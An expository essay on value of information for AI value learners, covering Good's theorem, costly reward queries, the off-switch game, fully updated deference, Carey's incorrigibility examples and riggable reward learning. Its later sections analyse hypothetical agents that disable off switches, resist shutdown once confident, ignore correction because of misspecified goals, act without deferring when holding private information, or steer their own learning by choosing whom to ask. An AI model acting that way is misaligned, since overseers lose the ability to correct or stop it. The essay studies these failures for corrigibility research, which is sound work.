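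In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms pictures the theorem as a graph. Here, the graph shows the expected utility of the best job against p. It is flat at 0.6 until p reaches 0.8, then climbs to 1. A truthful answer sends p to either 0 or 1, so its expected result lies on the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, and its value is the gap between that line and the graph at the present p. Because the graph never bends downwards, spreading p out around its present value can't lower the average expected utility. Skyrms shows that the theorem needs little more than this and the condition that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have later. The change in probabilities can come from an answer, an observation that nobody could put into words, or simply thinking.

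Besides a free answer, Skyrms notes, the proof assumes that asking doesn't change the facts or the available actions. Costello breaks this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action according to its new beliefs. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he learns has no reason to seek information, and neither does a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. Armstrong's cake-or-death agent refused a free answer for a related reason, since it scored its later actions by its old beliefs.

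The last assumption is a decision theory that weights the possible states by probabilities that don't depend on the action. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone may take a closed box alone or together with an open one that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor predicted that he would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box. If the experimenter offers him a free look inside first and warns him that the predictions are just as good for people who look, he declines. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there.

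### Leaving the question open

A value learner that meets all these conditions can still choose not to find out which utility function is intended. At p = 0.98, asking would use up 0.05 of utility and the answer would add only 0.032 in expectation, so the robot replants without asking and accepts a 2 per cent chance of ruining the garden. At p = 0.1 it waters, although one owner in ten would have loved a new garden. Both choices are right given its beliefs. Maximising expected utility gives it a reason to learn its goal only where learning would improve what it does.

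The robot's beliefs may be wrong, however. Suppose it has p = 0.98 in a group of gardens where only seven in ten owners are of the first kind. Replanting there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while asking first would earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The answer is therefore worth 0.48, but the robot estimates its value at 0.032 and doesn't ask. Overconfidence makes an agent less willing to ask the question that would correct it. Designers can guard against this by computing the value of the question at several plausible values of p, not just the robot's own.

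The value of an answer also depends on how often the agent will use it. With ten days left and p = 0.1, the robot would otherwise water every day and earn 6. A truthful answer raises this to 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, so it is worth 0.4, ten times as much as on the last day. At p = 0.98 the extra days add nothing, because the robot would replant on the first day anyway and learn as much from that evening's rating as from the answer. A ten-day season therefore lowers the bottom of the asking range from 0.125 to 0.0125 but leaves the top at 0.969.

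*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents, programs that book travel or order goods for the same person over many months. Suppose asking a user whether she prefers an aisle seat lowers utility by 0.15, and knowing the answer raises it by 0.05 per flight booking. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because asking would mean a net loss of 0.10. But over four flights, the answer would add 0.20, more than the 0.15 lost by asking.

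One method has a language model estimate how often each kind of task will recur. The agent's planner then calculates how much an answer would improve typical tasks of that kind, and the agent subtracts the cost of asking once. On a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks per user, 34.4 per cent of the affordable preferences worth learning would justify that cost only through repeated use. An agent that considered only the current task when valuing questions learned 5.1 per cent of these, compared with 80.3 per cent for this method. Asking about everything unknown did worse than never asking. The method depends on forecasting future tasks and on preferences lasting, so designers should discount later uses if the user's tastes may change.

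### One answer worth nothing, two worth something

So far we have assumed that the owner's answers are truthful and final. Suppose instead that each answer is right 70 per cent of the time, that mistakes are independent, and that p = 0.5 on the last day. A yes raises p to 0.7 and a no lowers it to 0.3. The robot waters in both cases, so a single answer is worth nothing.

Two yeses raise p to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845, and the robot then replants. Its expected utility is about 0.69 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.09. Two yeses come up 29 per cent of the time, so two answers together are worth 0.29 × 0.09, or about 0.026, and three are worth 0.047.

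A robot that evaluates only one question at a time would therefore never ask the first. Suppose each answer costs 0.01. Asking two questions is then worth the cost, and the robot can lower the expected cost by asking the second only if the first answer is yes. If it may ask as often as it likes, the best policy is to continue until the noes outnumber the yeses by two, at p = 0.16, or the yeses outnumber the noes by five, at p = 0.99. This takes about seven questions on average and leaves a net gain of 0.084, which is better still. At 0.05 per answer, no policy of asking yields a net gain, although a single truthful answer would be well worth that cost. These results assume that the owner's mistakes are independent, because a second answer adds nothing if the owner would repeat the same mistake.

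In the 1940s, Abraham Wald studied when to stop gathering evidence and act. The classic solution is a policy with two thresholds. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains that someone who can keep buying evidence should do so while their belief is between the thresholds and act once it reaches either one. The thresholds stay fixed because the current belief already summarises all past evidence and the money spent on it is gone. If evidence is too expensive, the best policy is to act on the prior.

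*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives a similar example with measurements. One item has a known value of 1, and another's value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Measurements are so noisy that a single one isn't worth making, so an algorithm that looks one step ahead returns the known item without measuring. Several measurements in a row are worth making, because the value added by each one rises until the third and then falls.

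The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly, since the number of possible sequences of questions multiplies with every step. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013), which deals with diagnostic expert systems, offers a partial remedy that takes little computation. The system ranks the possible observations by their individual net values. If none is positive, it evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net value, the system makes the first observation in the ranking. It can still miss a good combination further down.

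### Paying to see the reward

An agent may also have to pay for its ordinary ratings. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) considers an agent that chooses at every step both an action and whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the resulting reward. Unseen rewards still count. The simplest case is a bandit, a set of options called arms, each with an unknown average reward. The agent makes n choices and wants to lose as little as possible compared with always taking the best arm and never paying.

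They argue that the best policy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query has the same information at the next step but one fewer step in which to use anything new it learns, so querying can only have become less valuable. The garden answer likewise loses value as the season runs out. Wald's problem has no time limit, so his thresholds stay constant.

Deciding when to stop querying is the hard part. One more reward usually doesn't change which arm looks best, so an agent that estimates its value greedily puts it near zero and stops too early, as the robot did with its 70 per cent answers. The usual exploration methods don't help either. Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* why an agent using either of two popular ones never queries at all. Optimism assumes that uncertain rewards are high, and Thompson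 sampling draws one possible world at random from the posterior. In both cases the agent then plans as if the assumed world were real, so it has no reason to incur the query cost to observe a reward it takes as known.

A fixed cost for each observation also increases the worst-case loss. Suppose an agent makes n choices between two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ. Telling the arms apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, and choosing the worse one every time loses nΔ. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses only Δ, so learning which arm is better loses about 1/Δ. The worst case is where these two losses are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), and the loss there is of order n^(1/2). If every observation has a constant cost c, however close the arms are, learning loses about c/Δ². The worst case then moves to a gap of order n^(−1/3), with a loss of order n^(2/3). For a million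 choices, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It also estimates R, the regret it should expect if it committed to the best-looking arm now. It pays for another observation if and only if

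c × m < α × R

where α is a number that the designer chooses. Once the condition fails, the agent never pays again.

The rule avoids the greedy mistake because it counts the total cost of a run of queries. But R is what the agent would gain from knowing everything, and m queries may not change its decision. In the garden at p = 0.5, two yeses would change the robot's job, and its expected regret from watering is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With a query cost of 0.05 and α = 1, the rule compares 0.10 with 0.2, so the robot asks, even though no querying policy gains more than it costs. Schulze and Evans tested a version of the rule in larger problems and found that it queried far too much without tuning.

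Krueger and colleagues tested the original heuristic on simulated bandits with 10,000 choices, rewards of 0 or 1, and query costs of 2 and 50. Even the lower cost is twice the largest possible reward, but the agent can recover it over thousands of later choices. The heuristic never quite beat the best competing method at a given cost, but it was more robust across costs. With six arms and a cost of 2, it did slightly better than stopping at a time fixed in advance, and its results were much less sensitive to α than the other method's were to the stopping time.

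### Rewards that cannot change the plan

With several states, the agent must also decide which states' rewards to query. Some states are unavoidable, like the starting position in chess, which comes up exactly once in every game. Every policy collects such a state's reward equally often, so learning its size can't change the plan. By the zero-value condition in Good's theorem, the agent should never query it.

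That conclusion holds only if the reward carries no information about other rewards. Suppose the robot has to sweep the path every morning, and owners of the first kind rate this 0.3 and owners of the second kind 0.7. The rating can't affect whether the robot sweeps, but it shows which kind of owner the robot has, so it is worth as much as a truthful answer about replanting. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, the agents treated the reward of each state as independent, so the conclusion holds there. It can fail for a value learner with a short list of candidate utilities, because a single rating of any state can rule out a candidate.

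Krueger and colleagues ran their agents for 4,096 episodes in small environments, with query costs of 1 and 10. In a long corridor with a fork near the end, only the rewards after the fork were worth observing, and methods that estimated the value of information separately for each state did best. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same methods earned more reward but queried so often that, after query costs, they scored lower than methods that simulated the rest of the run to choose how often to query. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these results as a rigorous comparison.

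Schulze and Evans tried a more direct way to compute the value of querying. Their program, BAMCP++, draws possible worlds from the agent's posterior, simulates the results of different choices in each, and concentrates on promising branches. An earlier program of this kind hardly ever queried, because its simulated agents acted almost at random after querying, so querying never seemed worthwhile. In BAMCP++, the simulated agents learn from what they see during the simulation.

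On a bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the best possible return minus the cost of three queries. The older program did little better than chance. But with 15 trials left, 100,000 simulations were not enough for BAMCP++ to determine that the first query was worth its cost. On 25 random environments it averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that queries every action the first few times and 48.5 for the mind-changing rule. In a ten-state environment with 250 steps to plan for, however, it scored 32.9 and the simple rule scored 42.9. Information should be most valuable over long horizons, but that is also when its value is hardest for the program to estimate.

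A request can have a cost even when it doesn't reveal the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes experiments in which a costly request reveals the reward only with probability ρ, and in which some rewards can never be observed. If each request costs c and ρ = 0.2, the agent needs five requests on average to observe the reward once, so it should treat the cost of an observation as 5c. Requesting a reward that can never be observed is not worth any cost.

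### Stopping rules for questions to people

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a much simpler stopping rule for robots that learn a reward function by asking people to compare trajectories. The robot scores each question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, minus the question's cost. It should stop if and only if the best score is negative.

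This rule evaluates only the next question, but it is optimal when questions are valued by how much they reduce uncertainty. Asking other questions first never makes a question more informative, so a series of k questions gains at most k times as much as the best single one. If the best single question isn't worth asking, no series is. In the garden, the first 70 per cent answer reduces the uncertainty by 0.119 bits and the second by another 0.100. But the value for the robot's decision rises from zero with one answer to 0.026 with two, so the proof doesn't apply to that value.

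The two measures can also rank questions differently. When the ground is frozen and p = 0.5, a truthful answer about replanting provides a full bit of information but improves nothing. Designers who use information gain also have to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the owner's time. Information gain does have a practical advantage over the older approach of eliminating as many candidates as possible, because it accounts for whether the person can answer. With a uniform prior over speeds up to 10 metres per second, the older approach may ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which most people can't tell apart. In a user study, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

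*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of this work, adds demonstrations. It proves that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions. A comparison of two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, so comparisons are better for settling details than for getting a first idea of what someone wants.

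Recent work on language models has gone back to decision value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method for handling ambiguous requests. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a question and estimates how good its response would be after each. The assistant asks only if the expected value of responding after an answer, minus the cost to the user, exceeds the value of acting now.

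On simulated household tasks, where a user might want non-dairy milk in her omelette, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences when given examples of other users. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality but asked more often. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less, because it could also learn what they meant from a correction. This depends on mistakes being easy to undo, so it would not apply to a mistake like ruining a garden. An agent can weigh the delay of waiting for someone's approval in the same way as it weighs asking a question.

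Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead. It therefore has the same weakness that made the garden robot refuse its first 70 per cent answer. The experiments used language models as users, and real people may be less consistent.

### Refining one's own values

The questions so far have been about a utility function that is fixed but unknown. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for an agent that works out its own values in more detail. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and every way of sharing it seems to give one of them what it takes from the other. On reflection, the arborist realises he wants the seeds and the baker realises she wants the rind. "Share the orange" turns out to cover several actions, one of which suits them both.

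In the theorem, an agent takes the action A that it currently considers best and splits it into two more specific versions. It doesn't yet know their utilities u₁ and u₂, or the share q of A that the first version makes up. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's present utility for A equals the average it expects to assign after reflection, U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]. They also assume that it is uncertain enough about the outcome for an exact tie between u₁ and u₂ to have probability zero. After reflection the agent can choose the better version, and the larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them. Hence

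E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A)

and free reflection has strictly positive value. Good's theorem guarantees only that the value of a free answer isn't negative, because the answer may leave the best action unchanged. Here the assumption about ties rules that case out.

For instance, an owner might value replanting at 1 before thinking about what to plant. She may expect that either roses or wildflowers will turn out to be worth 1.3 to her and the other 0.7. Thinking about it is then worth 0.3. London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection has a fixed cost and is worth less than the last, she should continue until the next round is worth less than it costs. The assumption of falling returns excludes cases like the garden robot's, where the second answer was worth more than the first.

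The owner can pick roses over wildflowers, but a robot learning a fixed utility can't choose which kind of owner it has. It could split replanting into replanting for the first kind of owner, with a utility of 1, and replanting for the second, with a utility of −1. Because it can't choose between these, the split alone gains nothing, and the robot still needs evidence. Good's theorem covers facts like this one that the agent doesn't control, while London and Mohseni's covers distinctions that it does.

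The two theorems also measure the gain differently. London and Mohseni measure it by the utilities the agent will have after reflecting. If the garden robot thought about its values and came to prefer bare earth, it would score its later work by that preference. A value learner's intended utility is the owner's, which doesn't change when the robot reflects. By that standard, the same reflection could be harmful, because it could lead the robot to remove her lawn.

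## Deference to correction when little is left to learn

The garden robot's owner may see it heading for the lawn with a spade and shout at it to stop. A value learner treats her shout as evidence about what she wants, much like an answer to a question, so its reason to let her stop it depends on how much it can still learn from her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action but doesn't know the action's utility u to the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and defer to her, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

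Suppose she knows u and never makes a mistake. She allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if u is negative, so deferring yields max(u, 0) whatever u turns out to be. A robot that decides without her has to make the same choice for every possible u. The best it can expect is max(E[u], 0), where E stands for the average over its beliefs. Deferring is never worse:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

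The difference between the two sides is the value of the information in her decision. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose replanting is the garden robot's only remaining job, and it is worth 1 with probability p = 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Acting alone yields 0.8 on average. If the robot defers, the owner stops it in the bad case, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

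This result requires both that the robot is uncertain and that the human's decision depends on u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she pressed the switch at random, deferring would yield a mixture of acting and stopping, which can't beat the better of the two.

### Human error

If the owner decides wrongly 15 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.75. Replanting is worth 0.8, so the robot replants without waiting for her. In general, if her error rate is e, deferring is worth p − e and replanting is worth 2p − 1. For p above one half, the robot gains by deferring only if e is less than 1 − p, the chance that its best guess is wrong.

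| p | Replant without asking | Defer to an owner who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The more the robot learns about u, the less human error it tolerates before it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of u defers only to a perfectly rational human. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

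Any loss from deferring has a similar effect. If waiting for the owner lowers the payoff by 0.05, the robot stops deferring even to a perfect owner once p exceeds 0.95. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) showed that the original result holds only if getting human feedback involves no such loss.

The tolerable rate of user error can be low even when the agent is only moderately confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that can book a hotel for its user. It believes the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking her first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her reply is never misleading. If her reply is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking, because a wrong refusal usually loses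 far more than a right one saves.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes. Under that model, someone who is wrong 15 per cent of the time about a job worth 1 or −1 is wrong only about 0.5 per cent of the time about a job worth 3 or −3. A robot with p = 0.9 would let her decide about the second job. For a normally distributed belief about u with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer:

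Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C)

π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action with utility u, and π′(u) is its slope. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to u. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the utility that would be lost if those interventions were random. As σ approaches zero, so does the first term, but the second remains if the human still makes mistakes.

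Designers could try to keep σ high by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that learns from a human's orders over many rounds. It proves that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot eventually obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. This helps if the robot has learned the intended utility function, because it avoids the human's mistakes, but a robot that has learned the wrong one will disregard the orders that would have corrected it.

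### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about u only by letting the human use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide.

Suppose the garden robot can ask the owner twice without penalty, and each answer independently has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. If p = 0.9, the robot should cancel the replanting only if both answers are no. This plan is worth 0.852, compared with 0.8 for replanting without asking and 0.75 for leaving the decision to her. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though it benefits from listening to her.

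Neth explains that these can go together because Good's theorem assumes that the agent can still choose any action after hearing the answer, and deferring takes away that choice. After a single no from this owner, the robot still gives U1 a probability of 61 per cent, so it would replant anyway if it were free to choose.

The argument from fully updated deference extends this to an agent that has finished learning. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its example is an AI that is sure humans want the universe filled with paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. When they try to switch it off, it might let them because they know the colour and it doesn't. But it does better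 by its own standard if it finds out the colour, refuses to shut down and makes the paperclips.

Once an agent expects no more useful evidence, it maximises a fixed utility function, the average of its remaining candidates. A correction that can't change which action looks best has no value to it as information. An agent that foresees this may also resist shutdown earlier, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls deference "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

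This can happen because the list of candidates omits the intended utility. Suppose the garden robot has ruled out every candidate except U1. The owner objects to replanting because hedgehogs nest under the lawn, but none of the candidates takes the hedgehogs into account. She shouts at the robot to stop. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so the robot remains certain of U1, treats the shout as a mistake and keeps digging.

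The robot can also act alone when the intended utility is on the list but the evidence never distinguished it from its rivals. Suppose p = 0.9 only because the designers' prior favoured U1, and the owner would switch the robot off on 5 per cent of days under either U1 or U2, perhaps because of the noise. The robot then learns nothing from her use of the switch about which candidate is right. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, less than the 0.8 from acting alone, so the robot acts alone. The same reasoning applies whenever no evidence the robot could get, including her use of the switch, would distinguish the surviving candidates.

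In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had made a similar point about correcting the learning rule itself. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would want to know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because their complaints give it information about satisfaction without changing its instruction to maximise satisfaction.

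### Carey's examples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives numerical examples of agents that are uncertain about their goal but still ignore correction because of a programming error. In one example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. One system in ten has a programmer's sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

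The faulty system is uncertain which of its two values applies, but it rates the risky action higher under both. Learning which one applies would not change its choice, so no order can change it either. The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can use before the disaster, and tries several designs.

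| Design | Best average result for the human |
| --- | --- |
| The system decides whether to obey the button | Negative |
| The system is hard-coded to obey | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the system can avoid the situation in which the button works | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because working systems shut down too |
| As above, with a reward equal to what the system expects if it continues from the button | Positive if avoiding the button costs the system a little, negative if it gains a little |

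The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action first and then pressing the button. By then a working system has already earned 1, while a faulty one stops with 0. The later rows show how easily a capable system could undo this protection. In the last row, the human's result depends on whether the system gains slightly by bypassing the button.

The earlier theorems assume that the agent has the correct posterior, so they don't cover these cases. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem as the sign error. The examples show that an agent's uncertainty about some aspects of its goal doesn't protect it from errors in the aspects it takes for granted. Their probabilities and payoffs are invented, so they don't show how often such failures would occur.

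As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out features that the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model instead included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed.

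They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If a reward function estimated from a single order often recommends some other action, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. Carey points out that a system can pass this test and still disobey, because it may mistake two actions for one, predict every order correctly and then carry out the wrong action. If the action it fails to recognise is shutting down, it will pass the test and never shut down.

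### Whether an agent with the right utility needs correction

Russell replies that a well-designed agent wouldn't become certain of a terrible goal. It would start with a prior that rules out very little, ask permission while it was unsure and gradually converge on what people want. Once it had learned the right utility, correction would only make its choices worse. He adds that even if its final utility were slightly wrong, so that people received 99.9 per cent of what was possible, they would probably be much better off than without its help.

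Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which may happen long before it is certain. He also argues that even a perfect learning rule would produce an agent that does the right thing on its own, but not one that lets people fix a mistake in the rule. The essay concludes that the disagreement is about whether the agent could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model of the human utility function".

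The agent can converge on the intended utility function only if that function is on its list of candidates, its likelihood describes people correctly, and the evidence separates the intended function from its rivals. A weak prior helps with the first requirement but can't provide the other two. A wider list may even contain more candidates that predict the same evidence.

Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent measures how well people would fare, which the agent can't infer from how well a candidate utility function fits the data. For example, U1 and U2 fit the robot's ratings equally well, but a robot left with p = 0.9 will still ruin the garden if U2 is the intended function.

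His reply holds in some cases where identification is incomplete. If nearly the same plan is best under every surviving candidate, and the intended utility is among them, there is little to correct. If the best plan differs between candidates but the owner's use of the switch would tell them apart, the robot can still learn from her and has a reason to let her intervene. The danger comes when the robot's plan is wrong under the intended utility and nothing the owner does can show it that.

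Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knows the right utility function might still lack a key fact about the world and choose something the human knows to be disastrous. For example, a robot might know that its owner loves new flower beds but not know, as she does, that a gas pipe runs under the lawn. It would then need correcting even though it is right about her wishes.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

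The agent may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) shows that an assistant may then avoid deferring even to a perfectly rational human whose payoffs it shares. In the paper's example, the human wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system she has. The assistant has written some code and knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

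| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, she can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to let the code run only on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and defer only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

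Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the human lacks. When each has useful information that the other lacks, giving the human more can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking under the best plan, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

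Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves this with an example, which we adapt by raising one payoff slightly, because in the original the best plan ties with always deferring. The assistant sees which of three types of code it has, and the human sees which of four equally likely systems she has.

| | Type 1 (10%) | Type 2 (10%) | Type 3 (80%) |
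| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 50 | −100 | −1.25 |
| System 2 | −100 | 50 | −1.25 |
| System 3 | −100 | −100 | 1.875 |
| System 4 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

Without messages, the assistant should always defer, and she should allow the code only on system 4, which gives an expected payoff of 7.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it should use them to tell her whether the code is type 1 or type 2, and run type 3 without asking. This raises the payoff to 9.875, but the assistant defers only 20 per cent of the time. If it also deferred about type 3, it would have to use the same message for two types, and the payoff would be 9.75. With three messages, it can always tell her the code's type and defer, which raises the payoff to 10.375.

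Because both players share the payoffs in these games, the human benefits when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If it doesn't, the assistant's private information gives it a reason to bypass her in pursuit of the wrong goal. They also leave open how often cases like their counterexamples arise in practice.

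### The assumptions behind a guarantee

Even the argument that an agent will listen relies on assumptions about how it makes decisions. Neth notes that some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly. If it assigns any probability to updating incorrectly, it should refuse free information for at least one possible decision.

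Neth grants that an agent might still defer most of the time, but argues that a single failure could do irreversible damage. In an example he takes from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and thinks people's replies may mislead it, it may go ahead without asking.

Misleading replies seem the more practical of these worries, because people often misstate their preferences and a confident agent tolerates very little error. They also undermine one of the main attractions of the off-switch game, that designers wouldn't have to specify the right reward function. As Neth points out, whether the agent defers to a fallible human depends on its prior over people's preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human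 is not fully rational, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

Neth concludes that any proof of deference must rest either on strong assumptions, which may not describe real agents, or on weak ones, which prove little. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives deference its own utility, which takes priority over the task, so the agent has a reason to accept correction even when it has nothing left to learn.

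## When the choice of evidence steers the conclusion

Suppose the garden robot's owner shares the garden with her brother, and the designers let either of them settle whether it should replant. A yes raises p, the probability of U1, to 1, and a no lowers it to 0. The robot already knows that the brother would say yes and the owner would say no. If it asks her, it will water the lawn and earn 0.6. If it asks him, it will replant and earn 1. It therefore asks him and becomes certain of U1, although it learns nothing new from his answer.

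Using Bayes' rule with an accurate likelihood would prevent this. The robot expected the brother to say yes whichever utility function was the intended one, so his answer would leave p unchanged. But the value learner's formula allows any rule that assigns probabilities to utility functions given a history, and under the designers' rule the robot can choose its conclusion by choosing whom to ask.

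### The banker and the doctor

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function R_B gives 10 and the doctor's reward function R_D gives 1, whichever parent the child asks, because banking rewards are easier to get. An environment specifies how the world would respond to any action, which here is what each parent would answer. Whether the child can steer its own learning depends on its prior over the four possible environments.

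| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

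Under either of the first two priors, the child expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from asking either parent. Under the third, it expects 10 from asking its mother and 1 from asking its father, so its choice of which parent to ask determines its career.

To define these properties, let ρ(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed table η(R | μ), giving the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

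ρ(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent then learns about its goal only by finding out which environment it is in. If the parents agree, η assigns the banker's reward function to the environment where both say "banker" and the doctor's to the other. The agent can then identify its environment from either parent's answer.

A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy π makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to end up with,

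Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R ρ(R | h) R

Here R is a whole function, so the sum is a mixture such as half R_B and half R_D. The same must hold from any point partway through a history, or the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the average gives, for each R,

Σₕ P(h | π) ρ(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) Σₕ P(h | π) P(μ | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) P(μ)

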